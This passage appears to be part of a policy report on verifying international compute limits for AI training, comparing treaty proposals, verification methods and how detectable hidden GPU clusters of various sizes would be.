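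Licensing is more likely than reporting to entrench the leading companies, because a company can lose months waiting for permission but can keep working while it reports. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before each chip could connect. The check could stop a smuggled chip from working rather than just record that it was missing. The bill would also give the licensing authority power over every company that depends on those chips. Its effect on competition would depend heavily on how many chips someone could run without a licence.

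## Treaty proposals and the smallest cluster that can be found

A government that limits AI training at home can send the police to search a company it suspects. Under an international limit, the suspect may be another government, which can use its police, intelligence services and control of its airspace to protect a hidden cluster. Each country will want assurance that its rivals have no hidden clusters before it gives up anything. The lower a treaty sets its limits, the smaller the clusters that other countries must be able to find.

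### A draft agreement that starts at 16 chips

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that sees superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt its development, for decades if necessary. The agreement would set three limits on training:

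- **10^24 operations.** Nobody may train a new model with more than this.
- **10^23 operations.** Nobody may use more than this to train an existing model further. Many existing models took over 10^24 operations to train, and nobody can recall the ones with public weights.
- **10^22 operations.** Above this level, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

The ban would cover the trillion-parameter model from earlier sections, which takes 7.2×10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will make models trained at the limit more capable. The coalition could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

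To enforce these limits, the agreement would require any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored site. Chips would count as one set if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a job together. A building could therefore hold up to two standard eight-chip H100 servers without being declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

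With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of one exempt cluster could therefore break the ban only very slowly. But ten owners who secretly combined their clusters could do it in about ten weeks if scattering the chips didn't reduce efficiency. The agreement would forbid this, though countries would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips.

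Each country would register its clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and update the register every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to shared sites and use them remotely. The timetable starts with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then covers those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. It allows two years for the rest, although the treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for all clusters. The early steps would cover most of the world's AI chips, because a few large sites hold most of them.

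Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site. Inside each site they would use cameras, power readings and the other methods described in "Monitoring what a data centre's chips are doing". If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The agreement would also ban research into more efficient training, decentralised training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but consider this one necessary. By the estimate they use, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so without the ban even a 16-chip limit would eventually be too high.

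### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, do not propose a limit of their own. Most of them work at the think tank RAND, and they examine how rival states could check any rule on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. The checking country would have to establish four things:

1. The declared work is what the owner says it is.
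2. That work follows the rules.
3. The declared clusters do no undeclared work.
4. There are no hidden clusters.

A country that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these is hardest to check, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of catching it at that point. Even excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if a cluster is easy to hide.

The six layers are groups of methods, each meant to cover all four points without the others.

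| Layer | How it would work | Protection against hidden clusters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of its work | The chip refuses forbidden work | Attackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Inspectors follow chips from factory to destruction | The best version needs redesigned hardware |
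| Sensors | Power and other readings show how much work the chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample | Sealed servers refuse forbidden work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Staff report the site | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Inconsistent answers reveal the site | Staff may lie well |
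| National intelligence | Countries spy on one another | Agents or intercepted messages reveal the site | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three technical layers are not ready. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security hardware. Replacing 4 million H100 chips that turned out to be insecure would cost about $120 billion. The other three layers need no new technology and could start much sooner.

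Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, which is doubtful for the last three. A government that restricts a project to a small, carefully chosen and closely watched group weakens whistleblowing, interviews and human spying all at once.

The treaty proposals treat satellite images and searches for undeclared sites as supplementary measures, because a government could evade them by building underground or under water. Building under water would still risk exposure, because few companies have ever built an underwater data centre and their employees could reveal the project.

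### The limits in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set limits. One is the agreement by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The remaining four proposals describe verification methods without specifying the limits.

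The table converts limits on computing speed into an equivalent number of H100s, using the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The last column assumes 100 days of training at 40% utilisation.

| Proposal | Training ban, in operations | Training that needs a licence or monitoring | Clusters that need a licence or monitoring | Banned clusters | H100s needed to reach the training ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
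| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Above 10^22 | Above 16 H100s | None | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Above 10^25 | Above 100 H100s | Above 10,000 H100s | 290,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Above 10^25 | Above 1,000 H100s | Above 100,000 H100s | 290,000 |

The proposed limits above which training would be banned differ by a factor of 1,000. The highest, 10^27 operations, is twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, the largest known run, so a developer could repeat that run with a licence. The same run would be 500 times over the strictest limit, 10^24 operations.

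### Three tasks for an enforcer

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in these proposals into three tasks. An authority must keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find the existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitoring chips and tracking new ones will remain possible as limits fall, though monitoring will become more expensive because inspectors check each monitored chip individually. If monitoring fails, the authority can cut the power to a whole site, and if tracking fails, it can halt production at the few factories that make AI chips. This is optimistic, because both last resorts require the host government to cooperate. The two also acknowledge that parts of both tasks remain unsolved.

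The search for hidden chips fails first as limits fall, yet the proposals cover it in less detail. All eight include ways to control monitored chips, but the plans by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include no way to find hidden ones. Six of the eight would use satellites, and five would protect whistleblowers.

### What remains visible as clusters shrink

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 145 megawatts and is easy to spot if its owner makes no effort to hide it. Its large transmission lines show up even in public satellite pictures. Scher and colleagues note that an owner could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would also be visible. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such a cluster difficult, but not impossible, to conceal.

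**10,000 H100-equivalents.** Satellites can still find most sites of this size from their cooling equipment.

At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment no longer stands out, and the chance of detection falls sharply. Fewer people work at the site, and it leaves fewer permits and company documents.

**100 H100-equivalents.** Nothing visible from outside gives the cluster away.

Other sensors are of limited help. Drones and aircraft can take much sharper pictures, including from the side, but they still show only the outside of a building, and the host country can refuse them entry. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the site. Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals could expose an underground cluster, but someone has to place them nearby, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion about a site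 but not to search a country.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that clusters as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected if they are not concealed. They cannot rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They offer only a rough upper bound, the number of chips with no known owner, which they expect to be around a million after further tracing.

The 10,000 figure rests largely on one small study, the test of Clymer's satellite classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that one study is enough to show that detection at this scale is possible, though not that smaller sites are undetectable. The test used only known sites, so even the claim that detection is possible needs caution. Scher and colleagues also think that intelligence services can probably find clusters of around 10,000, but this is a judgement rather than a test result, and the services' actual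 capabilities are secret.

The figure will also change with the hardware, because the treaties limit computing power but cooling equipment indicates how much heat a site produces. By Epoch AI's power figures, a 10-megawatt site can run about 6,900 H100s, or 4,800 of the newer GPUs in GB200 servers, which have as much computing power as 12,000 H100s. Each more efficient generation of chips therefore lets an owner fit more computing power into a site that satellites may miss.

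### How far the limits fall below what outsiders can see

A cluster of 10,000 H100s is more than 600 times the size at which monitoring would begin under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues. A hidden cluster of this size could reach 10^24 operations in about three days at 40% utilisation, or in half that time with 8-bit numbers. It would reach Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit of 10^25 within a month.

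A limit of 10^27 is much easier to enforce from outside. The same hidden cluster would need about eight years to reach it, or four with 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 100,000 chips could reach it in under ten months, but would be far harder to hide. However, such a high limit permits training runs larger than any yet known. The licensing rules in the two proposals with this limit also start at 100 and 1,000 H100s, and remote sensing is of little use for clusters that small.

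The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because they were difficult to detect, as Scher and colleagues point out. An AI agreement could similarly begin with large clusters and add smaller ones as detection improved. They consider this workable but warn that a slow start would give governments more time to hide chips.

Better algorithms will weaken any fixed limit. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to understand the newest models and prepare defences before many others can build such models.

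### Records, inspections and informants

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and call the 16-chip limit "likely to be challenging". They chose that limit partly because a lower one would be even less feasible. Their plan for small clusters depends mainly on methods other than remote sensing. The table gives their ratings of how much each method would help one country check another.

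| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | High | High | Some | None | None |
| Electricity monitoring | High | High | None | None | None |
| Sales and supply records | High | High | High | High | High |
| Inspections | High | High | High | High | Some |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High | High |

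These methods should work fairly well when a government searches its own country in good faith. It can demand reports from owners and compare them with several years of sales records from companies such as Nvidia and Supermicro. It can also question technicians, buy back chips and run sting operations against smugglers.

A cluster is harder to find when a government hides it. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret state project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. But they estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the sellers' records for those chips end with a false buyer. Even the low estimate is enough for ten clusters of 10,000 chips each. Baker and colleagues also describe existing chips as a challenge for any system that tracks chips from the factory.

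Scher and colleagues argue that missing chips would remain a danger even if newly made chips soon outnumbered them, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Scher and Thiergart add that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The high rating for whistleblowers at every cluster size is hard to accept. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built the data centres. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of informing, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. With 20 people the chance would be 18%, and one or two people could run a 16-chip cluster. Baker and colleagues doubt that personnel-based methods would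 work for small-scale use of AI, and they expect automation to reduce the number of people a large project needs.

A treaty can protect and reward people who report violations. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would cancel confidentiality contracts that prevent such reports, and would offer informants and their families asylum. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests payments like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. A government could still stop its citizens from contacting inspectors, so the paper recommends regular in-person meetings.

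Under the agreement, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, so inspectors would need good leads to decide which sites to visit. At that rate, checking the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the American government has identified, which are among the best places to hide a cluster, would take almost seven years.

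A more serious weakness is that every inspection needs the consent of the whole executive council. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. But inspectors would still not know whether the suspected site contained any chips.

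Wasil and colleagues argue that several imperfect methods can make up for one another's weaknesses. If three methods each had an independent 50% chance of finding a cluster, at least one would find it 88% of the time. But the chances would not be independent against a careful government. It could put the cluster inside a power plant to hide its electricity use and much of its heat, and keep the staff small and closely watched to make leaks less likely.

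### What nuclear inspections suggest

Nuclear verification also differs between known and hidden sites. At known facilities, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals (Scher and colleagues). It has often learned of hidden activity from national intelligence services (Baker and colleagues). Information from member states helped it discover undeclared enrichment in Iran and led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. The agency also uses satellite images, but mainly to check countries' declarations and plan inspections (Wasil and colleagues).

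This precedent supports a plan that relies on tips to find small hidden sites. It also shows that countries will accept cameras and foreign inspectors in sensitive places. Scher and colleagues caution that precedents show such measures are possible, not that they will succeed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely credited with limiting the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built weapons, and North Korea withdrew. An agreement meant to prevent even one superintelligence would have to be more effective.

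### Sovereignty and the response to a violation

Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether enforcement is technically possible. They leave out commercial and legal obstacles, sovereignty objections, and the question of how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. They warn that such problems could cause an agreement to fail before the technical limits do. They also don't say what should happen after someone discovers a violation.

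Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, military and intelligence data centres would get less intrusive monitoring, which makes the agreement easier to accept but also creates a natural hiding place. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, could adopt the draft's rules without formally joining. It already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

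The draft allows trade sanctions, visa bans, cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes against violators. The ordinary dispute procedure gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 limit in about three days. One such run would not necessarily be catastrophic, since Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, and the draft permits faster action in an emergency. But a government would want strong evidence before attacking another country's data centre, and such evidence is hardest to get for small clusters. Baker and colleagues suggest milder responses to ambiguous findings: a request for an explanation, a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring or a temporary shutdown.

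A country could also leave the agreement openly, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or destroy its large clusters under supervision. If it refused, the other members would have to rely on sanctions or force, and sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.
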